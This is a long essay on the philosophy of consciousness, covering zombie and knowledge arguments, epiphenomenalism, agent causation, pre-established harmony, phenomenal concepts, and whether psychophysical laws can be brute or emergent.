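The physicist Sean Carroll developed the puzzle into an argument for physicalism in *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, although philosophers more often use zombies to argue against physicalism. He acknowledges earlier versions by Katalin Balog, Keith Frankish and others. Carroll compares a P-world, which contains only physical things, with a Ψ-world, which is fundamentally based on consciousness. Every particle in the Ψ-world behaves exactly as in the P-world.

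When a person in either world says "I have conscious experience", the same particles move for the same physical reasons. Non-physical consciousness plays no part in explaining the statement in the P-world, so Carroll concludes that it plays none in the Ψ-world either. Looking inward was the main reason for believing in non-physical consciousness, but it can't tell people which world they are in, because they would report the same thing in both.

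The philosopher Philip Goff, a panpsychist, replied that consciousness still explains what happens in the Ψ-world, because that world is made of it. Carroll answers with the example of two identical cups, one on a wooden table and one on an iron table. The iron holds up its cup, but the explanation of why the cup doesn't fall is the same for both tables. This answer only partly succeeds, because the iron does hold up the cup, so Carroll hasn't shown that consciousness in the Ψ-world has no effects. But he needs only the weaker claim that people would say the same things without consciousness.

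Carroll's *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* also gives an argument that mirrors the usual zombie argument. If we can conceive of a world in which consciousness is purely physical, and whatever we can conceive of is possible, then such a world is possible. If so, a physical duplicate of a conscious person would be conscious too, so zombies are impossible. Carroll admits that neither argument is likely to persuade people who already accept the other.

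Epiphenomenalists can reply that the evidence for pain is the pain itself, not what anyone says about it. When Ann says her finger hurts, she has the pain as evidence, and her zombie twin does not. This reply is consistent, but on their view Ann's brain would have made her believe she was in pain even if she had felt nothing. The pain might justify her belief, but it would not help cause it.

They can also say that a psychophysical law makes Ann's reports reliable. The brain state that makes her say "it hurts" also produces the pain, so she is right every time. But James's problem then arises for speech, because they still have to explain why the law links pain to the state that makes people report pain. According to Pautz, Chalmers himself has suggested it is lucky that the processes behind our reports come with consciousness.

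Another reply is that other views do no better. *Self-Stultification Objection* reports that William Robinson has argued this way for three decades, comparing epiphenomenalism with dualism, functionalism and the identity theory. The comparison with the identity theory is the least convincing, because on that theory Ann's pain can cause her report. Chalmers would say that an explanation of her report still doesn't need to mention experience. An identity theorist can answer that it does, under another name, just as an explanation that mentions H₂O mentions water.

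*Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* suggests that physics does not specify what causes what. Its equations describe how one state follows another, while causation is a one-directional relation that belongs to a different kind of description. Mental states could be causes in that description even if physical states determine everything that happens. But the proposal takes no position on felt qualities considered in isolation, so it does not show how a non-physical pain could make anyone say "ouch".

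In 2018 Chalmers coined the term "meta-problem" for the question of why people think consciousness is hard to explain. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, argues that every main position can explain why people report the problem, and that we cannot tell which explanation is correct. If so, what people say about experience counts against epiphenomenalism only to the extent that the epiphenomenalist's explanation requires more luck than the others.

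### Choices that no law determines

Many people think that free choices lack a determining cause, though few think the same of pains. Suppose Ann has to prick a finger to test her blood, and she chooses one on her left hand. According to Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century and Roderick Chisholm in the twentieth, if her choice is free, then Ann herself causes it and no earlier event determines it. Philosophers call this agent causation.

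Ordinary causes are events, such as a spark or a push, but in agent causation the cause is Ann herself. Her choice therefore has a cause, but not one that determines it. Agent causation does not require Ann to be a soul. O'Connor has defended it for people who consist of matter, while Hasker believes that an immaterial soul makes free choices.

In a 1934 lecture, Broad objected that a lasting thing can't explain why an event happens at a particular time. Ann existed yesterday too, so her existence doesn't explain why she chose at eight o'clock this morning. Defenders can answer that she chose then because she had certain reasons at that time. But this makes her reasons part of the explanation, and having a reason is a state or event, so it becomes less clear what the agent adds.

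Agent causation also needs causes that don't guarantee their effects. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe defended such causes in her 1971 lecture *Causality and Determination*. A doctor may know that a patient caught a disease from a sick person without knowing any law that everyone exposed in that way falls ill. Anscombe thought that causation consists in one thing coming from another, that we can recognise this in a single case, and that whether a general law covers the case is a separate question.

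Anscombe also discussed a bomb that explodes if a Geiger counter near some radioactive material reaches a certain reading. Nothing determines whether the counter will reach it, but if the bomb goes off, the reading caused the explosion. These examples show that a cause need not make its effect inevitable. They don't show that any cause is outside all law, since the doctor may not know the relevant law and statistical laws govern radioactive decay.

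The main difficulty for lawless choice is that some law seems to cover any pattern in Ann's choices, while choices without a pattern look like chance. If she chooses her left hand on odd days and her right hand on even days, an exact rule predicts what she will do. Suppose instead that she chooses the left hand 70 per cent of the time, with no other pattern. A statistical law with those odds would predict about 7,000 left-hand choices in 10,000 mornings, and the total would very probably be within a hundred of that.

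If there is no pattern, the record will look like a series of coin tosses. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible records of a hundred mornings, fewer than one in a thousand can be described in under ninety binary digits, so almost all of them have no description much shorter than a list of every choice. Any long record that can't be shortened in this way contains roughly equal numbers of lefts and rights and passes the usual statistical tests for a fair coin. So even a complete lack of pattern fits a statistical law, one that gives left and right a probability of one half each.

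Ann's past choices could fit a law without being subject to it, because a law would also apply to the choices she has not made yet. Someone who believes in lawless choice can say without contradiction that "70 per cent" only summarises what she has done so far, and that nothing prevents her from choosing the left hand only twenty times in the next hundred. But if she went on choosing the left hand about 70 per cent of the time for years, that would be a remarkable coincidence unless a law or standing preference were responsible.

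Chalmers raises a similar difficulty for the idea that a non-physical mind decides the outcomes that quantum mechanics leaves open. According to quantum mechanics, these outcomes are random, so if a mind chose them, there should in principle be a detectable pattern. One could also test whether a simulated brain with truly random outcomes behaved less rationally than a person, but Chalmers thinks that result would be very unlikely. On his reasoning, the mind's choices would either conflict with quantum statistics or make no useful difference.

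The best reply to the dilemma is that chance and law are not the only possibilities, because people act for reasons. Ann might choose her right hand because her left thumb is sore, or her left hand because she needs her right one for work. Either reason would explain her choice without making it inevitable. Leibniz wrote that reasons incline without necessitating, although he thought that people always follow their strongest inclination.

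Critics object that if Ann could have chosen the other hand with exactly the same reasons, her reasons don't explain why she chose this one instead. That seems correct, but a good explanation doesn't have to show why one thing happened instead of another. Exposure to a virus explains why Ben caught flu, even if Ann was equally exposed and stayed well. Something remains unexplained in both cases. Defenders of agent causation say that Ann herself makes the difference, but this doesn't explain why she chose one hand and not the other.

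The reply also applies only to choices, so lawless pain is much harder to defend than lawless choice. Nobody has a reason for feeling pain in the way that Ann has a reason for using her right hand. If the same brain state occurred twice and only one pinprick hurt, with no odds governing the difference, we could not cite a reason to answer the suspicion that the difference was chance.

### Matching without causation

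Leibniz thought that the soul and the body never act on each other. He compared them to two clocks that always agree, which could happen because one clock influences the other, because a workman keeps adjusting them, or because their maker built them so well that they keep the same time on their own. He believed that the soul and the body agree in the third way, which he called pre-established harmony. When a pin pricks Ann's finger, earlier states of her soul lead to a pain at that moment, while earlier states of matter lead to the prick. God chose the two series so that they would match.

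This harmony can be entirely lawful. For Leibniz, each soul develops according to its own law, and physical events follow physical laws. Anyone who knew how the two series matched could predict pain from pinpricks as reliably as someone who believed in psychophysical laws, but the prick would not produce the pain. Harmony would also answer James, because a good God might well make injuries unpleasant. James knew that the scientific defenders of epiphenomenalism would not accept that answer. Mørch sets it aside too, because theism has problems of its own, though readers who already believe in God have less reason to set it aside.

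Leibniz's theory of harmony has to assume a great deal, which is its weakness. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin each morning and pricks Ann's finger only if it lands heads, and Ann feels pain only on those mornings. If pricks cause pain, one law explains every case. Leibniz has to suppose that God foresaw every toss and chose a soul whose pains would match them. This is possible, but no result of the experiment could count against it.

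Brownstein (2025), in *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia*, finds a modern version of Leibniz's harmony in the pilot-wave interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which a wave guides particles that always have definite positions. The wave has many branches, so nobody has to arrange the match in advance. But the wave affects the particles and they do not affect it, so this resembles epiphenomenalism more than Leibniz's harmony. Brownstein thinks that experiences do have effects, because people write about the blueness of the ocean and the information must come from somewhere.

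The physicist Wolfgang Pauli and the psychologist Carl Jung explained the match differently. They proposed that mind and matter are two aspects of an underlying reality that is neither mental nor physical, an idea Atmanspacher (2020) restates in *The Pauli–Jung Conjecture and Its Relatives*. When this reality divides into mental and physical states, the states are correlated because they have the same origin, whereas Leibniz attributed the correlation to God. Neither kind of state causes the other.

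Atmanspacher's model for this is quantum entanglement. Two particles can be in a joint state in which measuring their spins along the same direction always gives opposite results. Neither particle has its result before the measurement, and on the usual view neither result causes the other. If each particle carried its own definite properties and nothing passed between them, a certain combination of the correlations for different measurement directions couldn't exceed 2. Quantum mechanics allows values up to 2√2, about 2.83, and experiments have measured values above 2.

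The comparison shows that correlation without direct causation or chance is a respectable idea, but it isn't evidence that mind and matter are related in this way. In physics, the violation of the limit rules out an ordinary explanation. Nobody has found a comparable result for pain and brain states, so the ordinary explanation, that one causes the other, has not been ruled out.

Atmanspacher distinguishes two kinds of correlation between mind and matter. Structural correlations are stable and repeatable, such as the one between stress and blood pressure. Induced correlations occur only in special circumstances, as when a grieving person notices an outside event that seems to express the same grief. Jung called such events synchronistic. Atmanspacher (2018), in *Dual-Aspect Monism According to the Pauli-Jung Conjecture*, gives three conditions for them: one event is inward and the other outward,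 a direct causal link between them seems absurd, and they share a meaning. Pauli preferred to call them meaningful correspondences and attributed them to an "acausal ordering".

Synchronistic events are much harder to explain by laws than pinpricks are. Atmanspacher accepts that they are generally not reproducible and that their meaning depends partly on the person who experiences them, so they are difficult to tell from coincidence. If the chance that someone thinks of a friend just before the friend telephones is one in ten thousand on any given day, it will happen to about a hundred people a day in a city of a million, and some of them will find it deeply meaningful.

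The theory is also less acausal than it sounds. Atmanspacher reports that Pauli and Jung allowed the mind to influence matter indirectly, by changing the underlying reality, which then changes the physical world. This influence is still causal. Structural correlations, which would include the pain of a pinprick, could be completely regular. A law could therefore still link particular brain states to particular pains, even if it did not imply that either produces the other.

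## Can experience be deduced from physical facts?

If a perfect reasoner could work out from the physical facts that a pinprick hurts, pain would be only weakly emergent, like the glider. Nobody would then need a psychophysical law or a soul to explain it. Many people who believe in such laws or in souls do so because they think no reasoner could work this out, however much physics he knew.

### Broad's archangel

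If chemistry is mechanistic, Broad's archangel can deduce everything about ammonia except its smell. Broad thought the archangel could not even know that ammonia had a smell unless someone told him or he smelled it himself.

Broad's reason was that qualities differ from motions. We can conceive of a movement that nobody has ever seen, because a direction and a speed are enough to specify it. But Broad thought that nobody could form the concept of sky-blue just by reflecting on colour in general or on other shades. This may go too far, since Hume thought that a person who had seen every other shade of blue could imagine a missing one. But an archangel who had never smelled anything would have no other smells from which to imagine a new one.

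So far the example might show only that the archangel lacks a concept. Suppose he gets the concept by sniffing ammonia from an unlabelled bottle. If he also observes what happens in his nerves as he sniffs, he can work out which substance was in the bottle. But he can do this only because he has observed the smell and the nerve change together, so he still hasn't deduced the smell from the structure of ammonia.

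An identity theorist could say that the archangel has discovered that the smell is the nerve change, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Broad's example makes it plausible that nobody could deduce the smell, but showing that the smell is non-physical takes further argument.

### Jackson's colour scientist

Jackson supplied such an argument in 1982, and Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, restated it to answer critics. A scientist called Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television lectures she has learned everything in completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, including the causes and effects of every brain state. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. The argument, with the intermediate steps that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* describes, runs as follows:

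1. Before her release, Mary knows every physical fact about people who see red.
2. On her release, she learns a further fact about them, which is what it is like for them to see red.
3. So nobody could have deduced this fact from the physical facts, because Mary reasons perfectly and did not.
4. If nobody could deduce a fact from the physical facts, the physical facts could have held without it. (This is the step from "cannot be deduced" to "could come apart".)
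5. If the physical facts could have held without it, it is not physical. (This is the step from "could come apart" to "is not physical".)
6. So there is a fact that is not physical, and physicalism is false.

Jackson's own argument is shorter. He thought physicalists must accept that anyone who knows every physical fact knows every fact, so Mary's ignorance is enough to refute physicalism.

Jackson also explained what Mary didn't know in her room. She didn't know about other people's experience of red, though tomatoes had looked a certain way to them all along. Her own experience of red wasn't part of her ignorance, because she had never had one and there was nothing to know about it. Jackson thinks her ignorance wasn't a failure of reasoning either, and that when she sees the tomato, she won't say she could have worked this out in her room with a few more inferences.

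### The zombie argument

Zombies, such as Chalmers's unfeeling twin, are the basis of another argument against physicalism. Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, uses P for the complete truth about the basic physical things in the universe and Q for some truth about experience, such as that someone is conscious. The argument is:

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
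2. If this is conceivable, it is possible. (This is the step from "cannot be deduced" to "could come apart".)
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false. (This is the step from "could come apart" to "is not physical".)
4. So physicalism is false.

A scenario is "conceivable" here if even perfect reasoning could not rule it out. The first premise therefore means that nobody could deduce Q from P. It is true if we can conceive of a world physically identical to ours in which one person's experience of red is slightly different, so it doesn't require a whole world of zombies.

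Things that seem conceivable often turn out not to be. Someone who has watched the R pentomino spread for a hundred steps in the Game of Life can easily imagine it growing forever, but the rules imply that it settles down after 1,103 steps. A physicalist may suspect that zombies are like this, and that a better understanding of the brain would reveal a contradiction in the idea. So far nobody has found one, and it is hard to say what it might look like. The rules of the Game of Life and the R pentomino's future both concern which cells are alive. But P describes only the structure and behaviour of matter, so it is not obvious how any reasoning from P could lead to a conclusion about how something feels.

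A well-known objection to the second premise is that something can be conceivable but impossible. We can conceive of water not being H₂O, but water is H₂O, and according to Kripke it could not have been anything else.

Chalmers replies that when people conceive of this, they are thinking of a possible world and describing it incorrectly. In that world, the rivers contain some other clear liquid, which philosophers call XYZ. If our own world turned out to be like that, we should say that water is XYZ. Given that our rivers contain H₂O, we should say that the imagined world has no water, only something that looks like it. Chalmers holds that the imagined world is possible in every ordinary example of this kind. We can't correct our description of pain in this way, because anything that feels like pain is pain. If we are imagining a possible world when we think of zombies, it is a world without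 experience.

The correction could still apply to P. The world we imagine might contain something that behaves exactly like mass but isn't mass, just as XYZ looks like water but isn't. Perhaps real mass has an inner nature that physics does not describe, and a world with that nature would have to contain experience. Chalmers accepts that his argument leaves this possibility open.

The last step, from "the physical facts could hold without the experience" to "the experience is not physical", is much less controversial. If a world could be physically just like ours but without pain, God would have had more to do after making the physical facts, as in Yates's test. The step works only if Q states that some experience exists, not that one is absent. A physicalist can allow that another world might have all our physical facts and some ghosts as well, because the possibility of extra things there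 does not show that there are any here.

Critics therefore mostly attack earlier premises. Some deny that Mary learns a fact. Others accept that she does, or that zombies are conceivable, but deny that anything follows about what is possible.

### Does Mary learn a fact?

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis argued that seeing the tomato gives Mary new abilities. She can now imagine, remember and recognise red, just as someone who learns to ride a bicycle gains a skill without necessarily learning a new truth about bicycles. Physicalists have no reason to expect lectures to teach every skill.

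Jackson replied by supposing that Mary had once heard a lecture on whether we can know what other people's minds are like. After seeing the tomato, she thinks she now knows more about other people's experiences. Then she remembers the lecture, worries that she is generalising from a single case, and finally decides that she does know. Her abilities stay the same throughout, so she must have been wondering about something else, which Jackson thinks was a fact about other people.

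Mary can't have been wondering whether other people's brains respond to tomatoes as hers does, as a defender of the ability reply could say, because she knew all the physical facts and so already knew that they do. Jackson's story is therefore quite persuasive, although he admits that he can't prove his premises. A simpler difficulty for the ability reply is that someone can know how a colour looks without gaining any lasting abilities. Someone looking at a paint sample knows how that exact shade looks to him, but a minute later he may be unable to imagine it or pick it out from its neighbours.

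Illusionists deny that there is any further fact to learn. In Dennett's version of the story, Mary's captors try to trick her by showing her a blue banana. She isn't fooled, because she has worked out in advance exactly how blue and yellow things would affect her. Dennett thinks people find this hard to believe because they imagine someone who knows a great deal of science rather than someone who knows all the physical facts. This is a fair warning, but Mary could detect the trick by noticing her reactions to the banana without having known beforehand how they would feel. The example will convince only those who already doubt that a feeling is anything more than such reactions.

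Jackson changed his mind in the late 1990s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He now thinks that someone who knew enough about the physical world could deduce what it is like to see red. In his *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson tries to explain why this seems so wrong. It usually takes work to learn how things are related to one another. For example, a visitor has to put together information from many days to find out whether today's weather is typical of Chicago at this time of year. It is much easier to see that something is round than that it is the second largest object in the room, because its roundness does not depend on the other objects.

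On Jackson's later view, sensory experience gives us information about complicated relations and functions inside us as quickly and easily as sight tells us that something is round. So we mistake it for information about the inner nature of something. Since this inner nature is clearly not physical, we conclude that it is something more than physical.

This would explain why Mary seems to learn more than she does, but it does not show how anyone could carry out the deduction. His reason for thinking it possible is still that our opinions about sensations have purely physical causes, and anyone who thinks experience acts on the brain would deny that.

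### One fact under two concepts

Many physicalists agree that Mary learns something and that zombies are conceivable. Identity theorists among them question whether an identity has to be deducible. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argue that physics explains water even though no one can deduce every truth about water from the basic physical truths by reasoning alone. If they are right, physicalists don't have to deduce the truths about pain that way either.

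Chalmers and Jackson replied in a 2001 paper that such deductions are possible if one starts from all the physical facts. Their example is Clark Kent and Superman. Someone who knew only a few facts about each might never guess that they are the same man, but someone who knew where every particle was at every moment could follow Clark Kent into the telephone box and see Superman come out. This method doesn't seem to work for pain, because following the particles in a brain only leads to more facts about particles.

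Balog (2012), in *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, points out a related difference, although she is a physicalist. Once we know how H₂O behaves, it makes no sense to suggest that water is a separate substance that merely accompanies it, but it still makes sense to suggest that pain merely accompanies a brain process. So even if identities don't need to be deduced, physicalists need to explain why the identity between pain and a brain process is so unusual.

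Their usual explanation is that we have special "phenomenal concepts" for thinking about our own experiences. In the room, Mary could think about seeing red only in terms of brain science. After seeing the tomato, she can also think of it as *this* experience. As Carruthers and Veillet put it in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, she gains new thoughts, but these may be about the same physical facts she already knew.

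John Perry and others compare phenomenal concepts to words like "now". A person might know when every train leaves a station but not which one is about to leave, because she doesn't know what time it is. On this view, Mary learns only that *this* is the brain state she had read about. Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, objects that this kind of ignorance depends on one's position. An observer who knew all the physical facts would know which brain state Mary was in when she saw the tomato. But if he had also grown up in a black-and-white room, he still wouldn't know what seeing it was like for her.

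Balog, Block and David Papineau give another account, on which a phenomenal concept contains the experience it is about, much as a quotation contains the words it is about. Mary can't form the concept in her room because her brain has not yet produced the state that has to go into it. Peter Carruthers used to think that phenomenal concepts were abilities to recognise an experience when it recurs. In *Reducing the Phenomenal*, he explains that he gave this up because people can recognise only what they have met before, whereas Mary can think "so this is what it is like" the first time she sees colour.

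The reply depends only on a claim these accounts share, that no reasoning in physical terms leads to a conclusion that uses a phenomenal concept. If that is true, zombies would be conceivable even if every pain were a brain process, so our being able to conceive of them would be no evidence that they are possible. This is the most promising reply for a physicalist who cannot believe that Mary learns nothing.

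### The master argument

Chalmers argues that no account of phenomenal concepts can do what physicalists want. His "master argument" has the form of a dilemma:

1. Either we can conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves who lack the special concepts, or we cannot.
2. If we can, the physical facts do not explain why we have these concepts, and there is a new gap like the original one.
3. If we cannot, then zombies have the concepts too. But zombies do not know what we know about experience, so the concepts do not explain our knowledge.
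4. So either the physical facts do not explain the concepts, or the concepts do not explain our knowledge.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that zombies know less than we do. Chalmers imagines Mary's zombie twin leaving her own black-and-white room. She gains the ability to sort red things from green ones, and she can think "I am in this state now". But she doesn't learn what it is like to see red, because seeing red isn't like anything for her.

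He makes the same point about the quotation account from an engineer's perspective. Suppose someone builds a system whose representations contain one of its own internal states, then replaces that state with a different one that does the same job. The system would carry on exactly as before and notice nothing. So it only ever knew that it was in "this state", not what the state was like in itself.

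Carruthers and Veillet reply that zombies know as much as we do, but about something else. People on a planet whose rivers contain XYZ instead of H₂O are right when they say "water is refreshing", but they are talking about XYZ. A zombie who says "I am in pain" might also be saying something true, about a state that plays the role of pain in its life but has no feel. They add that a zombie philosopher would find it conceivable that he had a zombie twin, and would say that physics left something out of his mental life. Since he has no experiences, his concepts must be the reason he thinks so, and Carruthers and Veillet conclude that our concepts are the reason in our case too.

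This answer threatens the second premise of Chalmers's zombie argument, that whatever is conceivable is possible. If a zombie's concept of "pain" picks out one of its physical states directly, the zombie can conceive of a physical duplicate of itself without that state, but such a duplicate is impossible. Conceivability would then not be a reliable sign of possibility in the zombie's world. The premise is supposed to be a general truth about reasoning, so if it fails in the zombie's world, it also fails in ours.

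Chalmers therefore has to say that the zombie is mistaken. He imagines two zombies arguing about whether consciousness exists, and thinks it plausible that the one who denies it is right. Both claims depend on what a zombie's words refer to, and nobody has very reliable opinions about that. Carruthers and Veillet's reply explains why a purely physical being might say everything that Chalmers says, but not how anyone comes to know what red is like, if a zombie couldn't have that knowledge.

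Balog agrees with Chalmers that it is more, and accepts a second gap. Physics can explain phenomenal concepts when we describe them in physical terms, but that description doesn't explain what Mary comes to know. When we describe them by how experience feels, they explain her knowledge but physics doesn't explain them. Balog holds that both descriptions may still fit the same physical thing. The special way we think about experience would produce both gaps.

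Chalmers objects that this simply assumes that an explanatory gap is compatible with physicalism, and Balog replies that his argument simply assumes the opposite. She calls this a stalemate and thinks only the overall simplicity and explanatory power of the two positions could break it. In *Thinking about Phenomenal Concepts*, Malatesti likewise argues that the master argument does not advance the debate.

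Balog seems right that Chalmers has not refuted physicalism in this way, but in this paper Chalmers claims only that phenomenal concepts do not support it. Physicalists who have another reason for their view, such as causal closure, can still use these concepts to explain why zombies would be conceivable even if they were impossible.

### What follows if the arguments succeed

If nobody could deduce experience from the physical facts, and those facts could have held without it, then experience is something beyond them. But this doesn't tell us whether it comes from a law of nature, belongs to a soul or follows no law at all.

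Zombies are physical duplicates of us in another possible world, so their possibility doesn't show whether physical duplicates in this world would have the same experience. Chalmers believes in psychophysical laws because he also finds it plausible that, in our world, two people with the same brain state always have the same experience. Someone could accept the zombie argument but deny this, and hold that pain arises without any strict law.

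Mary's case does not favour laws either. The philosopher Paul Churchland objected that if her story refutes physicalism, it refutes dualism too. A dualist could give Mary television lectures about the non-physical qualities of experience and the laws that govern them, and she would still learn something when she saw the tomato. Jackson answered that black-and-white lectures might contain the physicalist's whole story but not the dualist's, because the dualist says there are qualities such lectures can't convey. This is a good defence of dualism, but it also shows that Mary could know every psychophysical law and still be ignorant, so her ignorance is not in itself evidence of a missing law.

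The two arguments don't settle whether souls exist, since non-physical experiences might belong to a brain or to an immaterial subject. They also don't settle whether experience has effects. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, Chalmers (2002) leaves people who reject materialism three options: experience may act on the physical world, it may have no effect on it (epiphenomenalism), or it may come from the inner nature of matter.

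Broad wrote that if smells and colours depend on the arrangement of particles, the laws of that dependence are "certainly of the emergent type". The archangel's failure shows, at most, that he could not deduce the law. To find out whether such a law exists, he would have to check whether the same changes in the nerves always go with the same smell.

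## Can a basic law of consciousness be a brute fact?

If a law of nature linked a certain nerve change to the smell of ammonia, people could still ask why ammonia smells sharp instead of sweet. According to Broad and Chalmers, this question has no answer because the law is basic, a brute fact with no further explanation. Believers in psychophysical laws think that explanation has to stop somewhere and could stop with these laws. Their critics think that no brute fact could connect matter to feeling.

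### Must emergence be intelligible?

Thomas Nagel's 1979 essay *Panpsychism* starts from four claims: organisms consist only of matter, they really have experiences, their physical properties don't imply those experiences, and all of a complex system's properties follow from its parts and how they combine. If all four are true, the parts must have further properties that do imply experience. Woodward quotes Nagel's complaint that emergent properties "are not explainable in terms of any more fundamental properties, known or unknown".

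Galen Strawson argues for the last claim at length in *Realistic Monism* (2006). No single water molecule is liquid, but many molecules sliding past one another make up a liquid. This is easy to understand because we describe the molecules and the liquid using the same few ideas, such as size, charge and motion. Strawson compares it to getting a cricket team from eleven things that are not cricket teams. If the parts of a brain have no experience at all, their motions cannot explain a pain in this way.

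Strawson says that if Y really emerges from X, something about X, and X alone, must make Y arise. This is a claim about nature, so it doesn't matter whether humans could understand the connection. As he puts it, the connection must be intelligible to God. Without such a connection, he thinks, emergence would be "a miracle every time it occurs".

Strawson compares the emergence of experience to things without any size combining to make something extended, which he thinks is absurd. But in ordinary geometry a line consists entirely of points, each of zero length. A finite number of points has no length, but a line contains uncountably many, and their lengths can't be added up in the ordinary way. Strawson replies that nothing real could exist at a point, because there is no room. He admits relying on intuition, so the comparison won't persuade anyone whose intuition is different.

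Chalmers can accept that pain doesn't depend on the brain alone, because on his view it also depends on a law. Strawson may refuse to call this emergence, but that is a dispute about a word. Such a pain would not be a miracle in the sense of breaking a law of nature. Strawson's deeper objection is that a cause must produce its effect because of its own nature, and he blames the opposite view on a misreading of Hume. His argument is therefore powerful for people who think laws only describe what things do by nature, but much weaker for those who think, as in Yates's story, that God could make the physical things and then choose the laws that connect them to pain.

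### Natural piety and gravity

Alexander's phrase "natural piety" comes from Wordsworth. Broad called this attitude "philosophic jam", which helps people to swallow unexplained facts whole.

Broad also gave a reason to be careful about accepting brute facts. Chemists long thought that the differences between oxygen and hydrogen were ultimate. But nobody is logically compelled to accept such a claim, because a substance that looks uniform may have a hidden structure. Physicists later found that structure in the atom. Broad thought smells were different, because a hidden structure would only be another arrangement of moving parts. The philosopher Robert Adams (1987) similarly argues that scientists look for laws in geometrical or electrical terms, and that whatever mechanisms they find, the question of why these flavours go with those physical states will remain.

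Defenders of brute psychophysical laws often point to gravity. According to Newton, two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r². The law doesn't explain why masses attract, or why the constant G has its value. Einstein's theory explains why Newton's law is nearly right, but nobody has explained why Einstein's own equation holds. If physicists can accept an unexplained law of gravity, perhaps they can also accept an unexplained law linking physical states to pain.

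Strawson allows that the basic properties of the smallest things, perhaps including mass, might be brute. He objects only to brute facts that appear when things without experience come together in a certain way.

The difference here is real, but it is one of degree. Gravity acts between any two masses, and in Newton's theory the pull on one body is the combined pull of all the others. The same short law therefore covers an apple and a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, and the galaxy adds no new brute fact. A law that applied only to brains would have had nothing to apply to for billions of years. A law about integrated information would be more like gravity, since it could apply to any system whose parts affect one another. The comparison with gravity shows that a basic law can be unexplained, but not that a basic law can be about brains.

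### Nomological danglers

Feigl's phrase "nomological danglers" points to another difference from gravity. Masses affect one another, so many different experiments bear on the law of gravity. If experience has no physical effects, a law leads from the brain to experience but none leads back. Experience then dangles from the network of laws, in the sense that nothing else in the network depends on it.

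Smart wrote in 1959 that such laws have a "queer smell", and that if a philosophical argument seemed to require them, he would suspect "a catch in the argument". Watson (2013), in *Emergence and Cosmic Hermeneutics*, thinks this remark merely expresses a prejudice. Physicalists find dualism suspicious, but dualists think the feature that bothers physicalists is simply part of what consciousness is like.

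That is a little unfair to Smart, who had a reason for his suspicion. Other basic laws apply to simple things, but psychophysical laws seem to apply to patterns of activity in huge numbers of neurons. In *Psychophysical Harmony*, Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett set physicalism aside for the sake of argument and agree that this feature is odd. Watson hopes that these laws will seem less strange once people notice how much emergence there is elsewhere in nature. But patterns such as waves can be deduced from the behaviour of their parts, so they don't prepare us for a link between neurons and consciousness that nobody could deduce.

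If experience acted on the brain, it would no longer dangle. The law would then have physical consequences that scientists could look for, but it would conflict with causal closure.

### One law or a long list

Broad admitted that there must be at least as many basic laws as there are irreducible kinds of sensible quality, such as colour, smell and temperature. But one law for colour might not cover every shade. Even if we knew that colour always goes with vibrations, he argued, we could not predict that a vibration of a particular period would go with sky-blue. We would need either a separate law for each shade or a formula that gives the shade for any period.

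People can tell perhaps a million colours apart, so a list matching each colour to a state of the visual system would need about a million entries. A formula might need only three numbers for the state of the visual system, and a few constants, to give the hue, brightness and strength of every colour. For whole brain states, a list would be impossibly long. A group of only 300 neurons, each either firing or not, has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

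A single general law would leave fewer brute facts than a list of separate ones, apply to cases that nobody has examined, such as an octopus, and be testable. If the law is a formula with five adjustable constants, five observations may be enough to fix them, and a sixth can then refute it. No observation counts against a list, because someone can always add another entry.

But simplicity is not enough. Cutter and Crummett point out that a law pairing every physical state with the same experience of a buzzing noise would be even simpler. Nature also doesn't have to be simple. Broad said that the mechanistic picture of the world, with one kind of particle and one basic law, appeals to "our æsthetic interests" but has "no trace of self-evidence". The hope for a single psychophysical law has the same appeal and is no more self-evident. It is still the best answer to Smart, because a short law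 that predicted new cases correctly would look much more like the rest of physics.

### The collapse problem

Someone might try to eliminate the extra law by building it into the particles' properties. Elanor Taylor argues in *Power emergentism and the collapse problem* that this makes strong emergence hard to define. Broad thought that nobody could deduce a compound's properties from complete knowledge of its elements. But sodium has the property of forming a water-soluble compound with chlorine. If complete knowledge of sodium includes this property, anyone with that knowledge can deduce that salt dissolves in water.

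The same argument applies to pain. Suppose each particle in a brain has a hidden disposition to help produce pain when it is part of a certain arrangement. Someone who knew every property of the particles, including this one, could deduce the pain from their arrangement. Pain would then be weakly rather than strongly emergent.

One reply is to leave dispositions out of the description of the parts. This handles the sodium case, but Taylor says that other kinds of properties cause the same problem. She adds that a restriction needs an independent justification. If its only purpose is to protect a favourite example, whether something is emergent depends on which properties we decide to count.

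Jessica Wilson defends strong emergence by appealing to causal powers. In *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024), she holds that only two forms of emergence fit the cases philosophers care about, a weak one that physicalists can accept and a strong one that they can't. In the strong form, the emergent feature has at least one power that its base lacks. Wilson and Baysan answer the collapse problem by saying that the base has the new power only indirectly. For example, a brain state might be able to make someone cry out only because it gives rise to pain, whereas the pain has this power directly. They compare this to a chain of causes, in which the last cause brings about the effect more directly than earlier ones.

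Taylor objects that in a chain of causes, the last cause is the most direct because it is closest in time to the effect. If the brain state and the pain occur at the same moment, something else has to explain why the pain's power is more direct, and she doubts that powers alone can do this.

Taylor's own solution is to call a property emergent if there is no available explanation of why parts arranged in a certain way always have it. Saying that sodium forms a soluble compound because it has the property of forming one doesn't explain anything, since a fact can't explain itself. The hidden disposition to produce pain fails for the same reason. This seems the right answer to the trick, but Taylor admits that it has a drawback. An explanation can be unavailable even if there is no gap in nature, so emergence in her sense does not by itself show that pain is something beyond the physical.

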